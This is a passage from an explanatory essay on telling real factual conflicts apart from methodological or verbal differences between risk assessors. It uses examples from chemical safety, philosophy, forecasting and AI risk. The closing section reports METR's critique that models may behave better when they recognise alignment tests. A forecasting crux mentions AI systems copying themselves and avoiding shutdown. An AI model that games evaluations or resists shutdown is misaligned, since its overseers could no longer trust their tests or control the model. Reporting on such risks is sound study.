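| 5% | Leave the villagers out | Leave the villagers out |
| 20% | Include the villagers | Leave the villagers out |

If A uses a threshold of 50% and B uses 10%, they can agree that the probability of a crack in the wall is 20% and still give very different scores. They differ only in method, and the authority has to decide which threshold suits an evacuation plan. But if A thinks the probability is 5% and B thinks it is 20%, they disagree about the facts, and lowering A's threshold to 10% will not bring their scores together. A high threshold can also hide this disagreement. If both use 50%, both will leave the villagers out of their scores, even though B thinks a crack is four times as likely as A does.

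Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let officials weigh the consequences. A and B would make their disagreement much clearer by reporting 5% and 20% instead of "the wall will hold" and "it might crack". Rudner had anticipated this objection and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that the probability is correct, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough.

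Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists also face the choice Rudner described at earlier stages, for example when they set a significance level or interpret ambiguous observations. One of her examples is a set of slides of rat livers from a study of the toxic chemical dioxin. Pathologists examined the slides at different times and reported different numbers of tumours. If a borderline slide could reasonably go either way, a pathologist who worries more about missing a cancer has a reason to call it a tumour. Officials who later receive only the tumour count can't undo that choice.

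Inductive risk may explain part of the dispute over BPA. If EMA wrongly treated the chemical as dangerous, it could restrict packaging or feeding bags that patients need. If EFSA wrongly treated it as safe, almost everyone who eats packaged food would be affected, many of them for life. EMA would therefore have a reason to demand stronger proof of harm than EFSA. However, the joint report does not give this as the reason for EMA's standard, and the agencies may also disagree about how likely harm is. EFSA had experts estimate how likely the link between Th17 cells and disease was. A matching estimate from EMA would show how much of the dispute comes from its standard of proof, but the joint report does not contain one.

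The same reasoning applies to glyphosate. When millions of people use a product, even a very small increase in the chance of cancer could cause many cases, so someone might set a low threshold of evidence for a warning. That would not make the evidence stronger, and a regulator who wants more proof before imposing a warning need not believe that glyphosate is safe.

### Is the gap "only methodological"?

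Assessors differ only in method if they would still choose different methods after agreeing on all the relevant facts. For example, IARC classifies hazards and EPA regulates exposure, so they would still answer different questions if they agreed exactly how many cancers glyphosate causes at each dose.

A difference of method is also a disagreement about the facts when one assessor defends its method with a claim about the case that the other rejects. EFSA's choice of endpoint for BPA depends on the assumption that a change in mouse immune cells indicates a danger to people, while BfR's depends on the assumption that it doesn't. Each agency can cite guidelines that support its choice, but if they came to agree on how BPA affects the human immune system, at least one of them would lose its main reason for its endpoint.

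The disagreement over BPA is partly methodological. Scientists can't yet settle the question about humans, so the agencies have to rely on rules for dealing with uncertainty, and their rules differ. EFSA adds safety factors when it is uncertain, while EMA looks for more direct evidence before it accepts an effect. Both are reasonable ways to act without knowing the answer. Neither rule removes the uncertainty, though, and the agencies also dispute evidence that researchers could improve, such as the measurements of BPA in mouse blood. An official who attributes the whole disagreement to method has no reason to commission better measurements.

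The gap is only partly a conflict about facts. EFSA and BfR could agree on the conversion factor and still set different limits, because they deal with the remaining uncertainty differently. IARC's verdict on glyphosate does not contradict everything EPA concluded, although people on both sides often treat it as though it did.

### The case for keeping different standards

Regulators could respond to these disputes by giving every agency the same method. EFSA and EMA both supported more alignment under an EU programme called One Substance One Assessment. With a shared method, companies would no longer face two limits for the same chemical, and the public would find the advice easier to follow. Agencies would also find it harder to choose a standard that produces the answer they want.

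A single standard of proof would still be wrong for many decisions, because the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. That harm differs between a feeding bag that keeps a patient alive for a month and a food tin that people could easily replace. A hazard classification is useful for deciding which chemicals deserve more research, even if shoppers can't use it to decide whether to avoid bread.

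Using different rules about evidence also protects agencies from making the same mistakes. If they had all relied on the manufacturers' assays of glyphosate, nobody would have asked why the published assays were so often positive, and if they had all followed IARC's rules, they would have missed most of the negative results. Each side looked at evidence that the other discounted or never considered, so comparing the two sets showed more than either did alone.

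This argument supports different thresholds and different searches for evidence, but not different beliefs about how fast a mouse excretes BPA. EFSA, EMA and BfR could use the same conversion factor and the same estimate of how likely the change in Th17 cells is to lead to disease in people, while each keeps its own rule for how likely a harm must be before it acts. Similarly, the plant's authority could inspect the wall once, estimate the chance of a crack, and require an evacuation plan if that chance is above 10% but close the plant only if it is above 50%.

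## Which tests show that a conflict is real?

An authority that suspects a conflict about the facts can use five tests to look for signs of one before it pays for an inspection. The assessors first score the case again, then restate their claims without the disputed word, exchange their evidence and apply each other's frameworks. If a gap remains, they name an observable outcome on which their predictions differ. The order matters because one source of a gap can obscure another. If A's scores for the same tank vary by two points from week to week, a change in the score after A reads B's documents could be chance.

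### Scoring again, blind

Each assessor scores the same file again some weeks later, without seeing either original score. If the gap disappears, it was probably occasion noise. At the plant, A again gives the storage tank a 4 and B again gives it a 7, so the gap needs another explanation.

Even highly trained assessors often fail this test. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. In cases of atypia, where cells look abnormal but are not cancerous, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. In another study, agreement between pathologists on such cases was 48%. If pathologists contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict one another, two different diagnoses are poor evidence of a lasting difference of opinion.

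A gap can shrink on rescoring just because the authority chose the case for its large gap. Suppose the gaps between two assessors average zero over many plants, and half the variation in them is occasion noise. Plants with a first gap of 3 points will then have an average gap of about 1.5 points the second time. The second gap is the better estimate for these plants, because the authority selected them for their large first gaps.

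A gap caused by occasion noise can also return. An assessor who remembers giving a 7 may give another 7 to be consistent. An AI system that always outputs its most probable answer will repeat its score, although a trivial rewording of the file might have changed it. Even when neither problem is present, a returning gap rules out only occasion noise, so it could still come from other sources, including B's general severity.

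### Restating the claim without the disputed word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute *verbal* if it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. He retells a story from William James in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel but never gets behind it. People who agree about every movement can still disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel.

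His *method of elimination* detects such disputes without requiring anyone to define the word:

1. Ban the word.
2. Ask the two sides to state something they still disagree about.
3. Check that the new disagreement is part of the old one. Agreeing that the new claim is true, or that it is false, should lead reasonable people to agree about the original claim.

If people stop using a disputed word and have nothing left to disagree about, their dispute was probably verbal. This may happen to people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet once they stop using "planet". If they restate their disagreement with another suspicious word, they can ban that one too.

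At the plant, the authority asks A and B to stop using "severity" and describe what they expect from a leak:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical in the tank | 30 tonnes | 50 tonnes |
| People who would breathe a harmful amount | 200 | 600 |
| Time until help arrives | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

A and B agree about the 40-minute delay, but only B counts it in severity, so this part of the dispute is verbal. They still disagree about the amount of chemical and the number of people, so the whole dispute is what Chalmers calls *partly verbal*. The headcounts also show that B's higher score for people nearby is not just a habit of scoring high.

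The method can fail when a language has no other words for what the dispute is about. Chalmers's example is a language whose only moral term is "good". Its speakers could not restate a moral disagreement without that word, but the disagreement might still be real. Something similar could happen if A and B argued about whether a risk was "acceptable" and the authority banned "acceptable", "tolerable" and every related word. They might be unable to state their disagreement but still disagree about what the village should have to put up with.

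### When the word itself matters

A verbal dispute can still be important. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, discuss a story by the philosopher R. M. Hare in which a missionary lands on an island of cannibals. Both use "good" as their general word of praise but apply it to different people and actions. They seem to disagree, and philosophers have often concluded from such cases that both sides must mean the same thing by the word.

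Plunkett and Sundell reject this conclusion. People who mean different things by a word can still genuinely disagree, because they may be disagreeing about how to use it. They call such an exchange a *metalinguistic negotiation*. As they explain in *Metalinguistic Negotiation*, the speakers negotiate which concepts to use or how to make a vague term precise, without asserting incompatible things. The outcome can matter a great deal when other people act on the word.

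Chalmers also accepts that words can matter. Whether an act counts as "torture" may be a verbal question at one level, but the answer can greatly affect people's attitudes to the act. The meaning of a word in a law or contract can decide a case. He therefore calls a dispute *merely verbal* only if nothing important depends on the word. A and B's dispute about whether severity includes the delay is verbal but not merely verbal, because the local rule requires an evacuation plan at a severity of 6.

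Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that negotiating over words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. At the plant, for example, A and B could define severity identically and still disagree about whether to spend public money protecting the village. They could also negotiate at length over whether to call the top score "severe" or "critical" without disagreeing about any value. So anyone who finds a disagreement about a word still has to ask what depends on it.

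A dispute that survives restatement may also be about something other than facts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. At the plant, how much chemical the tank holds is a factual question, whether a cracked wall would let the gas reach the village is a causal one, and whether a villager's injury should count for more than a worker's is a moral one. More evidence about the tank could settle the first two questions but not the third.

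### Exchanging the evidence

Next, the assessors exchange the documents behind their scores, but not the scores for individual items, so that neither moves a score closer to the other's out of politeness or deference.

After reading B's newer inventory of the plant, A accepts that the tank holds 50 tonnes and raises the score for the quantity stored from 3 to 5, which brings A's total from 4 to 5. B reads A's documents and changes nothing. A still scores the people nearby at 5, and B still scores them at 7. A expects the wall around the tank to contain even the larger spill, so the new inventory does not change A's estimate of how many people the gas would reach.

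A study of doctors suggests that missing information is a common source of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 29,511 cases from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for evaluating AI models. In each case, usually two doctors judged whether a model's response met a stated criterion. The doctors disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

For 8,526 cases, they also knew what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained, because doctors had labelled it in a separate process. Uncertainty was *reducible* if it came from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, as when a patient asks about a medicine without mentioning a pregnancy. It was *irreducible* if there was no clear medical answer.

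| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Doctors disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only irreducible | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Doctors grading responses disagreed about twice as often when information was missing, but hardly more often when medicine had no clear answer. Two doctors can agree that a response describes an open question fairly. When the patient's circumstances were missing, though, each doctor may have imagined a different patient.

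If missing information caused the whole increase from 13.2% to 28.0%, supplying it would have prevented about half of the disagreements in those cases. But nobody tested this by supplying the information and asking the doctors to grade again. Borgohain and Mariathas compared different conversations, which may also have differed in other ways, such as the criteria the doctors had to apply. The labels explained only about 3% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed. Some of the rest may be occasion noise, but this can't be checked because no doctor graded the same case twice.

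Another difference is that A lacked a document that B had, whereas both doctors lacked the same information about the patient. If A and B were both guessing how many people work near the plant at night, exchanging files would not bring their assessments closer, and the remaining difference would look like a real conflict. The authority should therefore ask both assessors what they had to assume, and find out the facts where it can.

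If the assessors still differ after the exchange, another useful check is whether each has understood the other's evidence. For example, A can summarise B's case until B accepts the summary. The agencies in the bisphenol A dispute would probably pass this check, since they discussed the same mouse studies at length and still disagreed.

### Applying each other's frameworks

The assessors can now score the tank under both frameworks. B leaves out emergency response and gives the two remaining items equal weight, as A does. A adopts B's items and weights, and has to score emergency response for the first time. Because A also expects help to take 40 minutes, A gives this item a 9, as B did. The totals are:

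| | A's framework | B's framework |
|---|---|---|
| A's scores, after reading the inventory | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| B's scores | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The frameworks explain only part of the difference between the assessors. A's total rises by 0.8 when A switches to B's framework, and B's falls by 1.0 when B switches to A's, but the assessors still differ by 1.0 point when both use A's framework and by 1.2 points when both use B's. Even with A's new score for quantity, the plant needs an evacuation plan under either framework if B is right about the people nearby, but not if A is.

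Chalmers describes a similar method for arguments about definitions. Two philosophers arguing about what "freedom" is can introduce "freedom₁" and "freedom₂", one for each definition, and ask whether they disagree about either. A and B could likewise call their totals severity₁ and severity₂. If they agreed about both, the only dispute left would be which one the rule should use, but here they disagree about both.

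Agreement under a shared framework would be harder to interpret. If B's guidelines required assessors to assume that the wall would crack, A would have to score the tank as though the gas would reach 600 people, while still believing that it would reach 200. Their totals would match, which would hide the conflict. The authority can guard against this by asking each assessor which assumptions behind the score they believe.

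A new gap can also appear because an assessor is unfamiliar with the other's framework, especially if parts of it are unwritten. The raters who assessed melanoma studies needed training and written rules to apply even a published checklist consistently. A and B should therefore score a few practice cases under each framework, compare their answers and clear up misunderstandings before they score the tank.

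### Finding a prediction on which they differ

Two people with incompatible beliefs about the world should expect different things to happen. A thinks the wall would hold and the chemical would evaporate slowly enough to reach only about 200 people. B thinks the wall would crack and the chemical would spread, producing enough gas to reach 600. The authority could test the wall by filling the basin inside it with water and seeing whether it leaks.

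Before doing so, it can ask how each result would change the assessors' minds. Suppose they give these probabilities:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| The basin will leak | 10% | 60% |
| Gas would reach over 500 people, if the basin leaks | 70% | 80% |
| Gas would reach over 500 people, if the basin holds | 10% | 30% |
| Gas would reach over 500 people, before the test | 16% | 60% |

Each figure in the last row is the average of the two figures above it, weighted by the chance that the assessor gives to the basin leaking. Assessor A's figure is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 10% = 16%. The assessors are now 44 percentage points apart. They will be 10 points apart if the basin leaks and 20 if it holds, so the water test will narrow the disagreement either way.

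The gap narrows because the assessors disagree about whether the basin will leak. If A had also thought a leak 60% likely, A's overall estimate would have been 46%, 14 points below B's. The expected gap after the test would have been 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 points, the same as before. As long as one assessor's estimate stays above the other's, a test won't narrow the expected gap if both give each result the same probability, though it could still change both estimates.

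Such predictions can be hard to find. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for them through an *adversarial collaboration*, a research project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes the project, which brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. In the study, this meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

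Eleven participants were sceptics, including nine *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
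|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain why they remained so far apart. The arguments may not have caused the drop from 25% to 20% either. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

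The participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of a sceptic and a concerned participant, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even after the best questions were answered.

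Results from an earlier tournament run by the institute partly explain this. Experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term developments in AI but disagreed about extinction, and the arithmetic of the water test shows why shared predictions do little to close a gap. In the 2023 project, both the concerned participants and the sceptics thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

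The gap also depended on the question. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The disagreement about this century was still real rather than verbal, even though no near-term prediction was decisive, because it came mainly from different beliefs about events that would mostly happen after 2030.

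A vaguer question might have hidden the conflict. One sceptic told the researchers that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If the institute had asked only whether the risk was high, this sceptic and someone who put the risk at 25% could both have said yes. Chalmers calls this *verbal agreement*. The authority at the plant would make the same mistake if it asked A and B whether a leak would be "serious" and stopped when both said yes.

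These forecasts record what 22 people thought in the spring of 2023 and may not reflect current opinion. The institute later interviewed experts to find more informative questions about AI. For a group of eight superforecasters, the resulting questions about events up to 2030 were on average about nine times as informative as the AI questions with the most engagement on two forecasting platforms. This suggests that a careful search can find more informative questions than the popular ones. The institute did not compare the new questions with the best cruxes from 2023, so the result does not show that they would close more of the gap.

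### When a prediction fails to settle the matter

Both sides also have to agree on what counts as the predicted event. After the Forecasting Research Institute posted its results on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked what "avoid being shut down" meant. It might mean that an AI system could rent servers from several companies and restart if one copy was deleted, or that it could break into secure computing clusters, which the reader thought much harder. People who interpreted the phrase differently could watch the same system in 2030 and still disagree about whether the event had happened.

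An assessor may also explain away an unwelcome result. If the basin holds the water, B could point out that slowly rising water puts less strain on a wall than the sudden wave from a bursting tank. B could be right, in which case the water test was not a good test of the dispute. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports an experiment from an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, makes the general point that a theory may need extra assumptions to predict anything about a given experiment, so its supporters have little confidence in the prediction. It adds that looking for an experiment on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test something peripheral.

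The authority can find such problems before anyone fills the basin by asking A and B what they would conclude from each result. If B says that a dry floor outside the wall would not change B's assessment, the authority should look for another test, such as having an engineer calculate how much force the wall can withstand.

Even a good experiment may show that both sides are partly right. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether their collaborations had changed their own beliefs or their opponents'. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some had learned that the two theories held under different conditions. At the plant, the wall might contain a slow leak, as A expects, but fail if the tank burst, as B expects. The assessors would then have to estimate how likely each kind of accident is.

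### The diagnosis at the plant

The tests make it possible to divide the 2.0 points of the original three-point gap that the first breakdown attributed to measurement. Each of the two shared items had a gap of two points and a weight of 0.5 in A's framework, so each contributed 1.0. The gap on quantity closed when A read the inventory, but the gap on people nearby remained.

| Part of the gap | Points | How A and B found it |
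|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.5 | They expect the same delay, but only B counts it |
| Weight | 0.5 | B gives people nearby three times the weight of quantity |
| Missing evidence | 1.0 | A's score for quantity rose from 3 to 5 after A read B's inventory |
| Conflict about how many people would be exposed | 1.0 | They still expect 200 and 600 people, and differ over whether the wall would hold |

The exact numbers depend on the order of calculation. Under B's weights, the conflict would account for 1.2 points. But it is the only part of the disagreement that still affects the decision under either framework.

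A third of the gap is therefore a real conflict, but this does not show that B is right about the wall. Until someone tests the wall, the authority has two informed estimates of how many people the gas would reach, and its rule requires a plan under only one of them.

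## What should someone who has both scores believe?

An official may have to decide on the evacuation plan before anyone can test the wall. A and B have read the same documents, but A puts the chance that gas would reach more than 500 people at 16% and B puts it at 60%. Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* if they have the same evidence on a question and are equally good at judging it. Philosophers disagree about how much peers should change their minds when they learn each other's answers.

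### Three views of disagreement between peers

On the *equal weight view*, A should give B's opinion as much weight as A's own. The simplest way is to average the two scores, which would move both assessors to 38%. Adam Elga defended the view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) by asking what would happen if A always trusted A's own answer more. After twenty disputes, A would believe that A had been right in most of them. A could then conclude that A was the better assessor without having checked any answers, which Elga considered absurd.

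David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) uses the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic work out what each diner owes, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Apart from the calculations themselves, neither has any reason to think that the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident in their answers. But if one friend's answer were $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen allows that the other could reasonably conclude that it was wrong.

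Thomas Kelly took the opposite side in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). On his *steadfast view*, someone who has judged the evidence correctly may keep their opinion when a peer disagrees. If the documents support 16%, A has read them correctly and B has not, and it would be odd if A had to abandon a sound conclusion because of B's mistake. B's opinion is also based on documents that A has already taken into account, so counting it as further evidence about the wall might count the same documents twice. But people who have misread the evidence usually feel as sure as people who have read it correctly, so A will have the same reasons for standing firm even if B is right.

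Kelly later gave a peer's opinion more importance. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he defended the *total evidence view*, on which a reasonable belief depends on both the original evidence and what peers have concluded from it. His main objection to equal weight is that the original evidence no longer affects what A and B should believe once they know each other's opinions. Suppose the documents support a 30% chance, but A says 70% and B says 90%. If they split the difference, equal weight makes 80% a reasonable belief merely because they compared two bad readings of the documents. On the total evidence view, 80% is still too high because the documents themselves still count.

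The total evidence view doesn't specify how far A should move, and A can't find out by asking who read the documents correctly, because that is what A and B disagree about. Equal weight is easier to apply, but it doesn't always give a single number, because there is more than one way to average. In the forecasting project on AI, the sceptics' median estimate of a catastrophe ended at 0.12% and the concerned group's at 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds, which treats every doubling of the odds as the same step, corresponds to a probability of 1.7%.

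An official with both scores has one advantage over A and B, because the official has no earlier opinion of the wall to defend. The official should read the file if possible, since the two scores only summarize what the documents contain. Without the time or ability to read it, the official has little choice but to weigh the assessors by their reliability.

### When are two risk assessors peers?

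Elga counts two people as peers if, before thinking about the disputed question, one would expect each to be equally likely to be right if they disagreed. To judge this for A and B, the official could compare their predictions for small leaks, which happen often enough to leave a record. It also matters whether either has a stake in the result. If A works for the plant's owner, the experiment with forensic psychologists is a reason to expect a lower score from A than if A worked for the village council.

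The test is harder to apply when a dispute involves many related questions. Elga discusses two people who disagree about abortion and about most of the moral questions connected with it. Each has some reason to think the other judges such questions badly, so neither has to regard the other as a peer. A could reject B as a peer for the same reason if they disagreed about how concrete ages, how well the owner maintains the plant and how quickly ammonia evaporates. But this reasoning would let almost anyone dismiss a determined opponent, so an official should prefer evidence of competence that doesn't depend on who is right about the wall.

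Evidence about which assessor is more reliable can be mixed. Most of the sceptics in the AI project had excellent forecasting records, while the concerned participants knew more about AI. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so it is unclear which qualification should count for more. Giving the two groups equal weight is a way of dealing with this uncertainty, and better evidence of their reliability could justify unequal weights.

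### When averaging helps

Averaging is most useful when the scores estimate the same quantity and differ because of chance. For two assessors whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the error in the average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2, as in the discussion of independence. For n assessors, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. If a typical error is one point (σ = 1), the averages have these typical errors:

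| Scores averaged | Typical error, ρ = 0 | Typical error, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.89 |

Two independent assessors are therefore better than any number of assessors whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. An organisation adding one more assessor should choose a person with different training and sources, or an AI system unlike the ones it already uses.

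For a simple average to work well, the assessors also need to be about equally precise. If their errors are independent, with a variance of 1 for A and 4 for B, the simple average has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, so the official would do better to use A's score alone. A weighted average with 80% on A and 20% on B would lower the variance to 0.8, but the official has to know the variances to choose those weights.

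Averaging does not remove a bias that both assessors share. If both put every leak two points too low, so will their average.

### Recovering a signal from noisy ratings

Several imperfect scores can be useful even when no single one is reliable. The researchers who compared companies' ESG ratings have used the ratings' overlap to study stock returns. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), in *The Signal in the Noise*, explain that they treat each rating as a mixture of a company's true performance and noise, and proceed in two stages:

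1. They predict one agency's ratings from those of up to seven other agencies. The prediction keeps what the agencies have in common.
2. They test whether the predicted ratings, rather than the original ones, are related to stock returns, after accounting for financial variables, industry and time.

This method, called *instrumental variables*, more than doubled the estimated relationship between ratings and returns and made it statistically significant. Berg and colleagues estimate that noise makes up more than 60% of a rating.

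These two results are consistent. Suppose that 40% of the variance in one agency's ratings reflects true performance and 60% is noise. Because the noise is unrelated to returns, comparing returns with that agency's ratings will show only 40% of the true effect. Dividing the estimate by 0.4 corrects for this and makes it 2.5 times as large. If the agencies were equally noisy and their errors independent, a simple average of two ratings would recover 57% of the effect, an average of eight would recover 84%, and the two-stage method would recover all of it.

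Correlated errors would also weaken this correction. If the noise in different agencies' ratings had a correlation of 0.8, the first stage would treat most of it as signal, and the method would recover only about 45% of the effect. Errors could be correlated if several agencies relied on the same misleading company report.

The method also treats anything that only one agency measures as noise, even if that agency is right to measure it. And because the method estimates a relationship across many companies, it can't show which agency is right about a particular company.

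### When averaging fails

The average of A's original 4 and B's original 7 is 5.5, just below the threshold of 6 for an evacuation plan, so an official who averages the scores will not require one. Yet 5.5 isn't an estimate of severity as either assessor defines it, since B counts the delay before help arrives and A leaves it out. If the official averages their scores under one framework at a time, using A's revised score for quantity, the result depends on the framework:

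| | A | B | Average | Plan required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 4.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | No |
| Both under A's framework | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | No |
| Both under B's framework | 5.8 | 7.0 | 6.4 | Yes |

The official therefore has to choose a framework before averaging and can't use the average to make that choice. The German and European limits for bisphenol A raise the same problem. The mean of 0.2 and 200 nanograms is about 100, a limit no one has argued for. It is 500 times the dose that the European agency was confident would do no harm and half the dose that the German agency accepted.

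Even under a single framework, an average can describe an outcome that neither assessor expects. A expects the gas to reach 200 people and B expects it to reach 600. An official who prepares shelter for the average of 400 will have 200 places too many if A is right and 200 too few if B is.

For two scores of the same quantity, the average of their squared errors always equals the squared error of their mean plus a quarter of the squared gap between them. For example, if the true severity is 7 and the scores are 4 and 7, their squared errors are 9 and 0, which average 4.5. The mean score, 5.5, has a squared error of 2.25. Someone who wants to keep squared errors small should therefore prefer the mean to a score picked at random.

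A decision with a threshold is different, because a score closer to the truth doesn't help if it is still on the wrong side of 6. Here, averaging always leads to the same decision as A's score alone. If the official regards A and B as equally likely to be right, it makes more sense to say there is a 50% chance the plant needs a plan. Under the rule for weighing mistakes from the discussion of inductive risk, the official should then require a plan if going without a needed plan would be worse than preparing an unnecessary one.

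Averages can also be too cautious when the assessors have different evidence. Suppose an official initially puts the chance that the wall will crack at 50%. One engineer has tested the concrete and another has examined the foundations, and each finding alone would raise the chance to 70%. The average of the engineers' estimates is therefore 70%. But if the findings are independent, each multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise the chance to 84%.

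### Publishing only the average

The Future of Life Institute publishes only the average of its seven reviewers' grades in each domain. An average is less sensitive than a single grade to one reviewer's noise or severity. Confidentiality may also make the grades more honest, because reviewers who work with AI companies, or hope to, can give an F without the company learning who gave it. It also prevents a company from singling out its harshest reviewer to discredit the average.

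An average grade doesn't show readers how much the reviewers disagreed. If an A counts as 4, a C as 2 and an F as 0, seven Cs average 2.0, and so do three As, one C and three Fs. All seven reviewers consider the company mediocre in the first case, but six of them reject that description in the second, and a reader would want to know why. Because the reviewers choose their own weights, such a split could come from different priorities or from incompatible beliefs about the company. They also all receive the same file of evidence on each company, so a mistake in it could affect every grade.

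The institute publishes some of the reviewers' criticisms along with the letter grades. It could also publish the range or the full distribution of grades in each domain without attaching names. Readers might still guess who gave an unusually low grade, because the institute names its reviewers and two of them made strongly critical public statements about the industry for the 2026 index. Publishing only the range would reduce that risk and still show whether the reviewers behind a C agreed.

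### A gap as a warning about accuracy

If two scores for the same quantity differ by three points, at least one must be wrong by at least 1.5. A large gap therefore means that at least one score has a large error, but it doesn't necessarily make their average less reliable. If both assessors' errors are normal with the same variance in every case, the size of the gap is statistically independent of the error in the average. But cases usually vary in difficulty, and assessors make larger errors on the harder ones. A large gap then suggests that the case is hard and that the average is less reliable too.

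Research on reoffending supports treating disagreement as a warning. A study published in 2006 used four instruments to assess the risk of reoffending among 209 men serving prison sentences of at least two years. Trained clinicians interviewed the men and read their files to complete the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. Parole officers scored most of the men on the General Statistical Information on Recidivism (GSIR) when the men entered custody. All the scores were complete before the men's release, so knowledge of who had reoffended could not influence them. The outcomes came from police records.

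Where the instruments disagreed about a man's risk, every instrument except the GSIR predicted reoffending less accurately. The evidence is weaker for the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide than for the other two affected instruments, because a statistical test did not find that agreement changed the link between its scores and reoffending.

The researchers suggested, as a hypothesis for further testing, that the GSIR remained accurate because it relies on fixed facts about a person's history, whereas the other instruments leave more room for clinical judgement. If this is right, an official whose instruments disagree should rely more on the GSIR than on an average of all four. One result from 209 prisoners is not enough to establish that rule, but it is consistent with the finding that insanity acquittees returned to hospital more often when their evaluators had disagreed about releasing them.

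### The same conclusion for different reasons

Close agreement can also mislead, because two assessors may reach the same conclusion while each finds the other's arguments weak. In February 2026, Anthropic reported on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions, meaning actions against its developers' intentions. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report and other material, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

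METR agreed with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. METR (2026) criticised several supporting claims as weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main objection was to the alignment tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and because the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of. METR added that it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

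That difference could matter for the next model. Anthropic can run alignment tests before a release, but a new model has no record of public use. The two organisations could therefore agree about Opus 4.6 and disagree about its successor, even if both models had the same test results. Weeks without a major incident are also limited evidence about a rare catastrophe. Someone who doubted the deployment record for that reason, and also accepted METR's criticism of the tests, would have much less reason to believe that the risk was very low.

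The reasons differed even more in METR's next review, which covered the risk that Anthropic's models might automate research and development. Anthropic again called the risk of catastrophe very low. METR (2026) agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It objected to the small sample and the framing of an internal survey about use of the model, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded mainly by later evidence, including its own evaluations of the model. A reader who saw only two verdicts of "very low" might have thought METR had endorsed Anthropic's case.

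The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that by August the company had raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low". Readers should therefore not treat the March agreement about Opus 4.6 as a joint assessment of Anthropic's later models.

The latest of these reviews is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but disagreed about how close the company was to danger. It thought the models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold by then. KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's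 report understated how much AI development was accelerating.

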